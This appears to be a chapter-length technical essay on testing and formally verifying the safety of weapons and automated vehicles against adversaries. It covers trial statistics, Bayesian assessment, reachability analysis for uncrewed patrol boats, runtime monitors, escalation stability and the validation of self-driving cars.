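After running for 100 hours without failing, the system has a 91 per cent chance of lasting another 10 hours but only a 50 per cent chance of lasting another 100. To be even modestly confident that it will last through a long period of use, testers therefore need to test it for about that long.

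Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, and those that remain cause failures rarely and take longer to find.

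Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the formula for failure-free trials to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars do no worse, their developers would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, enough to observe about 96 deaths.

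These results are less discouraging for weapons than for many civil systems. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because they need sophisticated technology to protect against the enemy, even though simpler designs would better protect against the system's own faults. A gun that misses one attacking drone in a hundred may be good enough, and the 299 failure-free trials needed to support that rate are feasible. But an army would not accept a gun that fires on a friendly aircraft once in a hundred engagements. Showing that this rate was below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 failure-free trials with a friendly aircraft present.

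### Using evidence from before the trials

Before trials begin, testers usually know how the developer built the weapon, which parts of the software engineers have verified, and how similar weapons performed. Bayesian statistics lets them combine this evidence with the trial results. They first assign a probability to each possible failure rate. These probabilities form the prior, which they then update with the results. But few assessors can defend a complete prior, and when the trials produce no failures, its exact shape strongly affects the updated probabilities.

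Conservative Bayesian inference asks assessors for less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed for automated cars, the assessor states a confidence *c* that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal *g*, and a very small floor below which the rate cannot go. Many priors fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim that the failure rate is at most *p*, where *p* is a looser limit than *g*. After *n* clean trials, the assessor's confidence in that claim is at least

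*c*(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [*c*(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Under the worst prior, a good system barely meets its goal and a bad one barely misses the limit, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart.

For example, suppose a developer aims for one failure in 10,000 engagements and the buyer wants 95 per cent confidence that the rate is 1 per cent or less. An assessor who is 90 per cent confident beforehand that the weapon meets the developer's goal needs 76 failure-free trials instead of 299. An assessor who is 50 per cent confident needs 296, one who is 10 per cent confident needs 517, and one who is already 95 per cent confident needs none. For the cars, Zhao and colleagues found that 90 per cent prior confidence cut the 275 million miles to 69 million, while 10 per cent raised them to 476 million.

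The savings are therefore only as trustworthy as the prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulations, on verification of simple safety components, and on how often similar systems with similar evidence turned out to be sound. Such evidence can justify confidence in a missile's self-destruct mechanism. It is much weaker for the missile's performance against an enemy, because the simulations use the same threat models as the trials. The method also cannot support a claim that the failure rate is below the engineering goal, however many trials are completed without failure.

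The result also depends on what the assessor wants to claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved the problem for another claim, that a system will handle its next *m* demands without failure. The most pessimistic prior for that claim differs from the one for a limit on the failure rate. An assessor who uses the same prior for both may mistake an estimate that is too optimistic for a cautious one.

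*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines records that count failures without distinguishing their types. Its example is a monitor in an automated car, which can intervene when it shouldn't or fail to intervene when it should. A weapon can similarly fire at the wrong object or miss the right one. Suppose the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor would almost never make one of these errors, and the monitor then makes it once. The most cautious interpretation is that the monitor is bad, so confidence in it drops to zero, and no number of failure-free trials restores it. An assessor who saw only "one failure" in the record would conclude that confidence could recover.

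The same paper also examines trials that may be correlated. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, confidence first rises with the number of clean trials and then falls, eventually towards zero. A long clean run may mean that the system is reliable or that the tests all took place in easy conditions, and the second explanation becomes harder to dismiss when the run is extremely long. This is a worst-case result, and the decline starts later if the doubt is small. It is still a reason for concern about any plan to fire the same weapon at the same target on the same range thousands of times.

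### When the opponent chooses the conditions

All these calculations require testers to draw their trials from the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that engineers had no way to predict it in one environment from results in another.

Later calculations by Zhao and colleagues show that even a benign change of environment can require much more testing. Suppose a car has driven its 69 million failure-free miles in one city and the company wants to make the same claim in a second. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the company needs about 19 million more failure-free miles there. At 80 per cent confidence, it needs about 170 million. At 10 per cent or less, the guaranteed confidence in the claim is zero however far the car drives.

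For a weapon, the imitation opponent is the first city and the real opponent is the second. Testers have little basis for being 99 per cent confident that the real opponent is no harder to beat, and they can't collect failure-free trials against it before a war. Extra trials against the imitation can even be counterproductive in this model, because when a weapon wins every time, a cautious assessor has to take more seriously the possibility that the imitation is too easy.

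An opponent who has seen the weapon can also steer the fight towards a situation in which it fails, whereas cities don't change to cause crashes. A weapon that fails in one situation in 10,000 has a 74 per cent chance of completing 3,000 random trials without a failure, so the trials will probably miss the situation that the opponent is looking for.

Testers can write down how much this matters. Let *T*(*x*) be the share of trials in which the opponent behaves in way *x*, let *W*(*x*) be the share of real encounters in which it does so, and let *f*(*x*) be the chance that the weapon fails against that behaviour. The total variation distance between tested and real behaviour is

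*d* = ½ × sum over *x* of |*T*(*x*) − *W*(*x*)|

It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the tested and real behaviours have nothing in common. The difference between the two failure rates is

real rate − test rate = sum over *x* of [*W*(*x*) − *T*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*)

Because *f*(*x*) is never more than 1, this sum is largest when the weapon always fails against the behaviours that are more common in war than in the trials, and never fails against the others. The extra share of those behaviours adds up to *d*, so

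real failure rate ≤ test failure rate + *d*

Here is an example with three behaviours:

| Opponent's behaviour | Share of trials | Share of real encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct approach | 60% | 57% |
| Low approach | 40% | 38% |
| Unfamiliar manoeuvre | 0% | 5% |

The differences are 3, 2 and 5 percentage points, so the distance, which is half their sum, is 5 per cent. If the weapon passes 3,000 trials without a failure, its test failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, so its real failure rate is at most 5.1 per cent. With 3 million failure-free trials, the limit would still be just over 5 per cent. If the opponent uses the unfamiliar manoeuvre every time, the distance is 100 per cent and the limit exceeds 100 per cent, so the trials don't rule out any real failure rate.

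The bound can also be much too pessimistic. Suppose the opponent always flies low. The distance is then 60 per cent, which gives a bound of 60.1 per cent. But 1,200 of the 3,000 failure-free trials used a low approach, and those alone show a failure rate of at most 0.25 per cent against it. Testers can therefore protect themselves against an opponent who changes the mix of known behaviours by running enough trials of each one, instead of copying the mix they expect, but this doesn't protect them against a behaviour the trials never included.

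Nobody can measure the distance before a war, because doing so requires a sample of how the enemy will respond to the fielded weapon. Even combat recordings would be of limited help. A ten-second chase can unfold in trillions of ways, so almost every recorded chase would differ from every trial, and a direct comparison would put the distance close to 1 even if the enemy had not changed. Testers would instead have to sort the chases into groups such as "low approach", and two chases in the same group might differ in the detail that defeats the weapon.

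After a war, the inequality gives a minimum for the distance. The Excalibur shell was 97 per cent reliable in its American trial and had a 6 per cent hit rate in Ukraine in August 2023. If these figures had measured the same thing, the distance would have been at least 91 per cent. They did not measure quite the same thing, but an assumed distance of 5 per cent would still have been far too small.

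### Many copies, few independent trials

Firing more copies of a weapon doesn't always provide more independent trials. Suppose testers fire 20 missiles on each of five days, and all 100 hit. If the trials were independent, the failure rate would be at most 3 per cent. But if success depends entirely on something that stays the same all day, such as the weather or the jammer's settings, the testers have run only five independent trials, and the failure rate could be as high as 45 per cent. Most real tests fall somewhere between these extremes, and readers can't tell where if a report gives only the total number of firings.

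Identical drones can all fail together in use, and an average from single-drone trials can't show how often this happens. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a whole fleet fails together on fewer than 1 per cent of missions, testers need failure-free trials under 299 independent sets of conditions. Testing 299 drones under the same conditions isn't enough. An opponent who causes such a failure once can try to recreate the conditions that led to it.

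Giving the drones different software could keep one trick from defeating them all, but an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, casts doubt on how well this works. Programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of inputs. If they had failed independently, a typical pair would have failed together about once in two million inputs. Joint failures were much more common than independence predicted.

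Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, a separately written program is more likely to fail on it too. An opponent has good reason to look for these hard inputs. Littlewood and Strigini also report that experiments found different software more reliable than a single version, but testers can't calculate the benefit by multiplying the failure rates. They would have to measure joint failures directly, which would again take an enormous number of trials.

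### Where trials still work

Many failures have nothing to do with the opponent. A battery goes flat, a fin sticks, a fuse doesn't burn, or the software crashes when its clock reaches midnight. Faults of this kind caused five of the eight missed intercepts in tests of the American defence against intercontinental missiles. Testers know the temperatures, vibration and storage times that a missile will experience, so they can sample trial conditions from them. If 300 missiles launch properly under those conditions, testers can conclude that fewer than 1 per cent of launches will fail, whatever decoys the enemy uses. They should therefore record results for launch, guidance and target selection separately, so that uncertainty about decoys doesn't obscure what they know about launch reliability.

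Disproving a low failure rate can also take far fewer trials than proving one. If a developer claims that a weapon fires on friendly aircraft in one engagement in a million, a tester needs about 3 million clean trials to confirm it. If the weapon fires on a friendly aircraft in one of the first 20 trials, the claim is almost certainly wrong, because a weapon with the claimed failure rate would have only a 0.002 per cent chance of failing that early.

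Comparing two versions of a weapon takes fewer trials because testers can run both against the same attacks. Suppose the versions give different results in 14 of 200 simulated attacks, with the new version succeeding in 12 of those and the old version in two. If the versions were equally good, the old one would succeed in two or fewer of the 14 less than 1 per cent of the time, so the new version is very probably better against attacks of this kind. Testers don't need to know either version's true failure rate to make this comparison.

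The comparison is most reliable for improvements that an opponent can't easily exploit, such as a faster processor or a stronger fin. It is less reliable for tactics, because the opponent may respond to the new version, as in the example of the two radio channels.

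## Guarantees that hold for every opponent within stated limits

A fleet split evenly between two radio channels performs the same whichever channel the enemy jams, so its commander needs to know only that the enemy can't jam both at once. Engineers can reason about safety in the same way. They ask whether any opponent within stated limits could make a weapon fail, rather than counting how often it fails against a sample of opponents. If none could, the guarantee holds even if the opponent keeps its software secret, rewrites it or responds to every move. An opponent that exceeds the limits can void the guarantee, so relying on it requires knowing what the opponent can do.

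### When an uncrewed boat has to brake

Uncrewed boats already fight one another. On 12 September 2026, Ukraine claimed that one of its drone boats had used a machine gun to destroy a Russian one, as Altman and Ellis-Jones (2026) reported in *First-Ever Kill Of A Drone Boat By Another Drone Boat*.

Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat travels at 10 metres per second. It takes 1 second to react, then slows by 2 metres per second every second. Its developer wants it to stop before another boat comes within 50 metres. The developer doesn't know how the other boat will behave, but assumes it can't travel faster than 15 metres per second.

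The patrol boat covers 10 metres while it reacts and 25 metres while it brakes, so it stops after 35 metres and 6 seconds. In those 6 seconds the other boat can cover at most 90 metres. Together they can close 125 metres, so the patrol boat has to begin its stop when they are still 175 metres apart. In general, the trigger distance is

*D* = *v*²/(2*c*) + *wv*/*c* + *r*(*v* + *w*) + 50

where *v* is the patrol boat's speed, *c* its braking, *r* its reaction time and *w* the other boat's top speed.

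Apart from the 50 metres, this formula comes from Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*. They used a theorem prover, a program that constructs and checks mathematical proofs, to show that a robot following the formula never hits a moving obstacle while the robot itself is moving. The obstacle can move in any direction at any speed up to its limit, and change both at any time, so one short calculation covers every path it could take. The proof treats the obstacle's top speed as a symbol, so a developer who learns of a faster boat can put the new number into the formula without repeating the proof.

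If the developer sets the trigger at 175 metres and the other boat turns out to be faster than 15 metres per second, the guarantee is false:

| Other boat's speed | Distance the boats close | Gap when the patrol boat stops |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 125 m | 50 m |
| 20 m/s | 155 m | 20 m |
| 25 m/s | 185 m | None, because they collide first |

Against a boat that can do 25 metres per second, the trigger would have to be 235 metres.

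An analyst could easily set the limit on an opponent's speed too low. Baird Maritime's *VESSEL REVIEW* of the Stormrunner, an eight-metre uncrewed boat, gives a cruising speed of 27 knots (13.9 metres per second) and a top speed of more than 40 knots (20.6 metres per second). An analyst who had recorded the boat only while it was cruising might think 15 metres per second was a safe limit.

Even with the right number, the guarantee covers only the patrol boat's own conduct until it stops. Mitsch and colleagues call this passive safety, because the other vehicle may still run into the robot after it stops. On a factory floor, that collision would be the other driver's fault, but at sea an opponent may cause it deliberately. In July 2026 the US Navy drove a drone boat with an explosive warhead into a decommissioned warship, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb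 Boat for the First Time* (2026). Against a boat like that, stopping only makes the patrol boat easier to hit. The 50-metre requirement also doesn't cover gunfire, which is how the Ukrainian boat reportedly won.

Mitsch and colleagues also prove a stronger property, passive friendly safety, in which the robot leaves the other vehicle enough room to stop as well. If the other boat reacts and brakes as the patrol boat does, it needs about 71 more metres, which raises the trigger distance to 246 metres. The extra room would help with a careless fishing boat or a nervous foreign patrol, since both would try to stop.

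### Pursuit games

The patrol boat could turn or flee instead of braking, and either might be a better response. Reachability analysis considers every response and computes the states from which the opponent can force a failure whatever one's own system does. The mathematician Rufus Isaacs developed much of the underlying theory in the 1950s by studying games in which one player chases another. His book *Differential Games* includes applications to warfare.

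The central equation, which engineers call the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, describes how the outcome depends on the current state and the time left. In the version that Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) give in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, it is

∂*V*/∂*t* + max over *a* of min over *b* of [∇*V* · *f*(*x*, *a*, *b*)] = 0, with *V*(0, *x*) = *g*(*x*)

Its terms have these meanings:

- *x* is the state, a list of numbers such as the boats' positions, speeds and headings.
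- *a* is one's own command and *b* is the opponent's, each within its limits.
- *f*(*x*, *a*, *b*) is how fast each number in the state changes under those commands.
- *g*(*x*) is the safety margin, here the gap between the boats minus 50 metres. Zero or less means failure.
- *V*(*t*, *x*) is the margin at the end of the encounter if both sides play perfectly from state *x*. The clock counts up to zero, so *t* = −20 means that 20 seconds remain.
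- ∂*V*/∂*t* is how fast *V* changes with the clock if the state stays the same, and ∇*V* is how much *V* changes with a small change in each number in the state.

The product ∇*V* · *f* is therefore the rate at which the boats' movement changes *V*. One's own side picks the command that maximizes this rate, and the opponent picks the one that minimizes it. The two parts of the equation sum to zero because, when both sides play perfectly, the final margin they can expect stays the same.

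For example, suppose the patrol boat flees in a straight line at 10 metres per second and the other boat chases it at 15. Each extra metre of gap now means an extra metre at the end, so ∇*V* is 1 and the part in brackets is 10 − 15 = −5. The final margin is then the present gap, minus 50 metres, minus 5 metres for each second left. The pursuer can force a failure from any gap of up to 150 metres with 20 seconds left, from up to 350 metres with a minute left, and from anywhere with unlimited time and open water. But if the pursuer could only do 9 metres per second, the patrol boat could keep its distance for as long as its fuel lasted. A small error in estimating the pursuer's speed can therefore reverse the answer if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the patrol boat's speed.

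The equation as written measures the margin only at the end of the encounter, but a collision is a failure even if the boat later sails clear. To catch failures at any moment, engineers add the condition that *V* can never exceed *g*.

The analysis also assumes that at each instant the opponent sees the weapon's command before choosing its own, though it can't foresee later commands. Real opponents rarely have this advantage, so the analysis is pessimistic, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the enemy being slow or badly informed.

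### What happens when the state grows

Computers usually solve the equation on a grid, with a value of *V* for every combination of the numbers in the state. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) used three numbers to describe a chase between two aircraft, with 81 grid points for each number, or 531,441 points. At the same spacing, six numbers would take about 282 billion points and thirteen would take about 6 × 10²⁴. A defence against ten attacking boats might need two coordinates and a heading for each boat. Those 30 numbers would take about 10⁵⁷ points, far more than any computer could store.

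Engineers can sometimes split a large problem into smaller ones. Bansal and colleagues describe exact results for a small-drone model with ten state variables, which researchers obtained by analysing parts of the drone's motion separately. For groups of attackers and defenders, a program can solve the game for each attacker-defender pair, then match defenders with attackers they are certain to stop. If it can match six of ten attackers, at most four get through. Fewer might get through, because the method ignores defenders who could stop an attacker together.

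Others replace the grid with a neural network that learns to estimate *V*. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports results on test problems with up to 80 dimensions. But a network only approximates the solution, and it sometimes labels a dangerous state as safe. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, search for such states and use them to retrain the network.

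Givens and colleagues instead train the network to make cautious estimates, by a margin they choose. They prove that the exact solution to their adjusted equation never labels a dangerous state as safe. The trained network only approximates that solution, so they check it at 200,000 random points. This gives them 99.9 per cent confidence that its violations of the equation stay below a measured bound on 99 per cent of the states they sample from, but an opponent may look for the other 1 per cent.

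In their simulations, each network took over an aircraft's controls whenever it classified the state as unsafe, and every run started from a position that the exact solution had shown to be safe. Against a simple pursuer in the three-number chase, aircraft collided in 17.8 per cent of runs without this protection, 4.6 per cent with an earlier type of network, and none with the cautious network. The researchers then described the same chase with six numbers and used a pursuer controlled by another neural network. The aircraft with the cautious network collided in 7.8 per cent of these runs, although perfect play would have prevented every collision.

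*Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) uses optimization to check mathematically, rather than by sampling, whether a neural network has a given property. For networks small enough to check, this would cover the cases that sampling could miss, but the proof would still assume that the opponent stays within the stated limits.

### Contracts that the opponent has not signed

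An assume-guarantee contract is a promise about a system's behaviour that holds only while stated assumptions about its surroundings are true. The patrol boat's developer guarantees that the boat will have stopped before another boat comes within 50 metres. The developer assumes that no boat exceeds 15 metres per second, that the radar reports every boat by the time it is 175 metres away, and that the brakes work as measured.

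Engineers who build both sides of a contract can make sure its assumptions hold. If the braking software works only if other boats are detected by the time they are 175 metres away, the radar's developer can guarantee detection at 200 metres, and testers can check that on a range. But nobody on the patrol boat's side can guarantee the other boat's speed, because that boat's owner never agreed to the limit and gains by breaking it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for automated cars, relies on similar assumptions about other drivers, but those drivers want to avoid a crash.

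A contract has the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantee holds", and that statement remains true when an assumption is false. If an enemy boat arrives at 25 metres per second, faster than the contract assumes, and rams the patrol boat, the patrol boat has still met its contract. An investigator who checked only the contract would find nothing wrong with the patrol boat.

### Monitors and deceived sensors

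Developers can enforce some contracts while a system is in use by adding a runtime monitor, a component that watches the system and switches to simpler, verified behaviour when it approaches a limit. In the simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, an advanced controller that nobody has fully verified normally runs the system. Before passing on each command, a monitor predicts the next state:

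command sent = advanced controller's command, if the predicted state is safe

command sent = backup controller's command, otherwise

This rule follows *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022). A developer could let a neural network steer the patrol boat and verify only the monitor, the switch and the braking routine, which are much simpler. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) extends the idea to systems with many components, each with its own contract. ASTM International's standard practice F3269 covers the use of such monitors in aircraft whose software is too complex to verify in the usual way.

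The backup behaviour has to be safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which rolls a fighter aircraft and pulls up when it is about to crash into the ground. This works well because the ground is fixed, so climbing takes the aircraft away from it. The patrol boat has no equally safe backup against an enemy that wants to ram it, because the enemy can pursue it.

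Monitors can do more to protect people from the weapon itself. A monitor could stop a gun from firing outside a mapped area or after a set time. It would need data on the gun's position, its direction and the time, but no assumptions about enemy tactics. An enemy might still defeat the gun, and could interfere with any satellite navigation used to find its position. A gun on a fixed mount could store its surveyed position instead.

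Enemies can also deceive the monitor's sensors. If a jammer makes other boats appear 40 metres farther away than they are, the patrol boat begins its stop at a true distance of 135 metres, and a boat approaching at 15 metres per second is only 10 metres away when the patrol boat comes to rest. With an error of 60 metres, the two collide before the patrol boat has stopped, even though its monitor, switch and brakes all work correctly.

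Mitsch and colleagues prove that a robot can stay safe with inaccurate sensors if it allows for the largest possible error. Engineers can measure that error for a radar that nobody is jamming. If an enemy might jam the radar, the guarantee must also assume a limit on the error the enemy can cause, and analysts know much less about that limit than about a boat's speed.

Making the monitor quicker to stop the patrol boat replaces one weakness with another. If the boat stops whenever it loses its radar picture, an enemy can stop it with a jammer, but if it carries on, the enemy can approach unseen. Comparing the radar with a camera makes an undetected approach harder, because the enemy would have to fool both in the same way. But if the boat stops whenever the two disagree, the enemy can stop it by fooling only one.

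### Two responses in a loop

The patrol boat's guarantee doesn't cover escalation, in which each side's response provokes a larger one from the other. The small-gain theorem addresses this. A system's gain is the largest ratio of the size of its response to the size of whatever provoked it. If two systems are each stable alone and the product of their gains is below 1, they are stable together. The theorem also requires the loop to be well-posed, meaning any given outside disturbance leads to exactly one outcome. *Frequency-Domain Representation of First-Order Methods* (2021) credits the theorem to George Zames, who published it in 1966.

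Suppose two countries keep drones ready along a border. Country A sends up *r* drones for reasons of its own, plus at most *p* drones for each one that country B has in the air. Country B sends up at most *q* drones for each of A's. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers in the air once both sides have responded. Then

*a* ≤ *r* + *pb* and *b* ≤ *qa*

so *a* ≤ *r* + *pqa*, and if *pq* is below 1,

*a* ≤ *r* / (1 − *pq*)

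If A starts with 10 drones, A's gain is 0.8 and B's is 1.1, the product of the gains is 0.88 and A never has more than 83 drones in the air. If B's gain is 1.3 instead, the product is 1.04, and each round of responses can be 4 per cent larger than the last until one side runs out of drones or someone intervenes, much as the two booksellers' prices rose.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Two systems whose gains multiply to more than 1 may still be stable if their responses counteract each other. *Compositional small-gain and small-phase stability analysis* (2026) uses the timing of responses to prove stability in some of these cases, but this requires knowing more about the opponent.

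Country A can choose its own gain. With a gain of 0.8, it is safe with any opponent whose gain is below 1.25, and with a gain of 0.5, it is safe with any opponent whose gain is below 2. It would need a gain of zero to be safe with every possible opponent, which means never responding to B's drones.

Country B's gain is hard to learn in peacetime. Its software might not respond to 19 or fewer drones but launch 100 in response to 20, which is a gain of 5. Country A would measure a gain of zero in every incident with fewer than 20 drones, and it could find the threshold by experiment only by triggering the launch.

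### Choosing the limits

All these guarantees require a numerical limit on what the opponent can do, which has to come from intelligence. For the patrol boat, that limit is the other boat's top speed, which depends mainly on its engine and hull, the parts analysts can learn most about from captured equipment. Analysts don't need to predict when the enemy will attack or turn away.

Recordings alone can't provide an upper limit on speed. A boat recorded at 15 metres per second may be able to go faster, however many similar recordings there are. Stated figures can be just as open-ended, even for one's own equipment. Baird Maritime's *VESSEL REVIEW* of two uncrewed interceptors delivered to the US Marine Corps gives their top speed only as more than 25 knots (12.9 metres per second). Analysts can estimate an upper limit from engine power and hull shape, but the enemy could fit a bigger engine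 or send something else. An aerial drone at 50 metres per second would require a trigger distance of 385 metres.

The developer could assume a very fast opponent, but the patrol boat would then stop for more vessels. Suppose it guards a harbour entrance 450 metres wide from the middle. A trigger of 175 metres leaves a lane 50 metres wide along each shore where other vessels can pass without stopping it, whereas with a trigger of 235 metres every passing vessel stops it. An enemy who learned this could hold the patrol boat in place with a cheap dinghy.

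When Givens and colleagues left out part of the training objective in one experiment, their network became so cautious that it labelled every state unsafe. It therefore never labelled a dangerous state safe, but aircraft under its control collided in 34.8 per cent of runs, about twice as often as aircraft with no protection. The network had probably lost the information it needed to steer, since it no longer distinguished better states from worse ones.

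In the same researchers' tests, the network's protection lasted until the error in the aircraft's speeds was about as large as the safety margin they had built in. A margin of 0.05 covered a pursuer about 5 per cent faster than expected and an evader 5 per cent slower. A margin of that size would not have helped against the Stormrunner, whose top speed is at least 37 per cent above the 15 metres per second that the patrol boat's developer assumed.

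The limit has to cover what the other boat could do next, so it cannot be based only on the speed measured during the encounter. If the other boat approached at 10 metres per second, a trigger based on that speed would be set at 145 metres. The boat could hold its speed until it reached that distance, then accelerate quickly to 25 metres per second and reach the patrol boat before the patrol boat stopped.

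Engineers can also calculate the most capable opponent the system can withstand. *Robust STL Control Synthesis under Maximal Disturbance Sets* (2024) does this for disturbances in general. If the patrol boat keeps its present speed and its radar detects small boats at 300 metres, no trigger setting can keep the 50-metre gap against anything faster than about 36 metres per second. A commander can compare that figure with new intelligence as it arrives.

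Changing the design can make the guarantee less sensitive to the assumed limit on the opponent's speed. If the patrol boat travels at 5 metres per second instead of 10, it needs only 149 metres to stop safely against a boat travelling at 25. The original 175-metre trigger would then be enough even though the assumed speed limit was wrong. The patrol boat would take twice as long to cover the same area.

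The commander still has to pick a limit. A commander who plans for boats moving at up to 20 metres per second when 25 is possible has judged that faster boats will be rare enough to accept. That judgement relies on an estimate of how often the enemy will send faster boats, and the guarantee was supposed to make such estimates unnecessary.

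## How automated vehicles are validated against unknown road users

Makers of automated cars also have to decide how badly others might behave. They can't control the drivers, cyclists and pedestrians a car will meet, or test it with all of them. But they can observe traffic for as long as they like before deciding, and they have probably done more work than any other civilian engineers on machines that interact with strangers.

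### Known and unknown scenarios

A car can hit someone even though nothing in it has broken, for instance if its camera works as designed but misses a pedestrian in front of a low sun. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, is the international standard for hazards that come from gaps in the specification or the limits of sensors and software. It sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developer knows about them. For a car that brakes for pedestrians, the four areas might contain these:

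| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian on a crossing in daylight | A pedestrian whom the camera misses against a low sun |
| Unknown | A man on stilts, for whom the car would stop, though nobody has tried it | A man carrying a large mirror, which the car would take for open road |

Developers change the car to handle known unsafe scenarios or keep it out of them. They search for unknown unsafe scenarios in simulation, on tracks and on the road. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes the aim as proving that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown unsafe ones.

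A developer can estimate how often something new will turn up, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If test cars have recorded 10,000 hazardous encounters, and 30 kinds appear only once, the chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is about 0.3 per cent. This estimate works only if the next encounter comes from the same traffic as the first 10,000, so it fails against an opponent who looks for something new and can raise the chance to 100 per cent.

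ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who suddenly turns the steering wheel while the car is driving itself. It excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, and most of what an enemy does to a weapon would resemble one or the other.

### What a car may assume about other drivers

A car that allowed for everything other drivers could do would never be able to drive, because any oncoming driver could swerve into it. People learn from experience what to expect of others, and a white paper from IEEE, an engineering association, explains that automated cars need assumptions too. The IEEE 2846 standard sets a minimum list of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users in various scenarios. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) expressed such assumptions as numerical limits on movement,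 which they took from recorded traffic. IEEE also publishes guidance on choosing the numbers, but warns that complying with it "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system".

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns limits of this kind into driving rules. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) defines a safe following distance as one at which the rear car won't hit the front car even if the front car brakes as hard as it can:

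*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

- *v* is the rear car's speed and *u* is the front car's.
- ρ is the rear car's reaction time.
- *a* is the most the rear car might accelerate before it reacts.
- *b* is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
- *B* is the hardest the front car might brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while reacting, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (45 mph), the reaction time is 1 second, *a* is 2 metres per second squared, *b* is 4 and *B* is 8. The safe distance is then 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

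The rear car doesn't need to know what the front driver intends, but it does need the right value for *B*. If the front car hits a lorry and stops dead, it doesn't travel the 25 metres it would have covered while braking, so the rear car needs a gap of 81.5 metres instead of 56.5. With only 56.5 metres it crashes, even though it followed the rule. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes the goal as a car that never causes an accident, which is a weaker goal than never being in one. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, sets out the guarantee as an assume-guarantee contract.

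RSS relies more on other drivers when two cars approach each other in the same lane. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the rules, explains that both cars share responsibility for avoiding the collision. With the same figures, each needs 81.5 metres to stop, so the safe gap is 163 metres. If the oncoming driver keeps going at 20 metres per second instead of braking, the cars collide after about 4.5 seconds, before the first car has stopped. The patrol boat's rule assumed only that the other boat had a top speed. A car that assumed no more than that about oncoming drivers could not use an ordinary two-lane road, where they pass a metre or two away.

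### Simulated road users

Developers also test cars in simulations based on recorded traffic. The simplest method replays a recording and puts the new software in place of the car that made it. If the new software brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded car behind doesn't respond and hits the simulated car. Replay can also hide a danger, because a driver who slowed to let the original car in will slow at the same moment in the replay, however abruptly the simulated car pulls out.

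In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Li, Gulino and colleagues (2023) at Waymo, the American robotaxi company, call the gap between the car's recorded and simulated positions "pose divergence". They set up a public competition to build simulated road users that react to whatever the automated car does. According to *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), which describes that year's winner, each entry starts from a recorded scene, simulates up to 128 road users for eight seconds in steps of a tenth of a second, and does this 32 times. The training data included almost 487,000 scenes.

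Entrants simulate each scene 32 times because a driver who stops at an amber light might as easily have gone through. The scoring program uses the 32 simulations to estimate how probable the real outcome was. If the real driver was travelling at 8 metres per second at some moment and 16 of the 32 simulated drivers were close to that speed, the probability is about 0.5. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, or 0.69. If only two were close, the penalty is 2.77. The program repeats this for measures such as acceleration, distance to the nearest object and time to collision. Collisions and departures from the road typically count double, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026).

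The 2023 winner's final score was 0.517 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a simulator that follows written rules instead of learning from recordings, scored 0.653 in the 2024 challenge. The scores come from different years, so they don't show that rules work better than learning.

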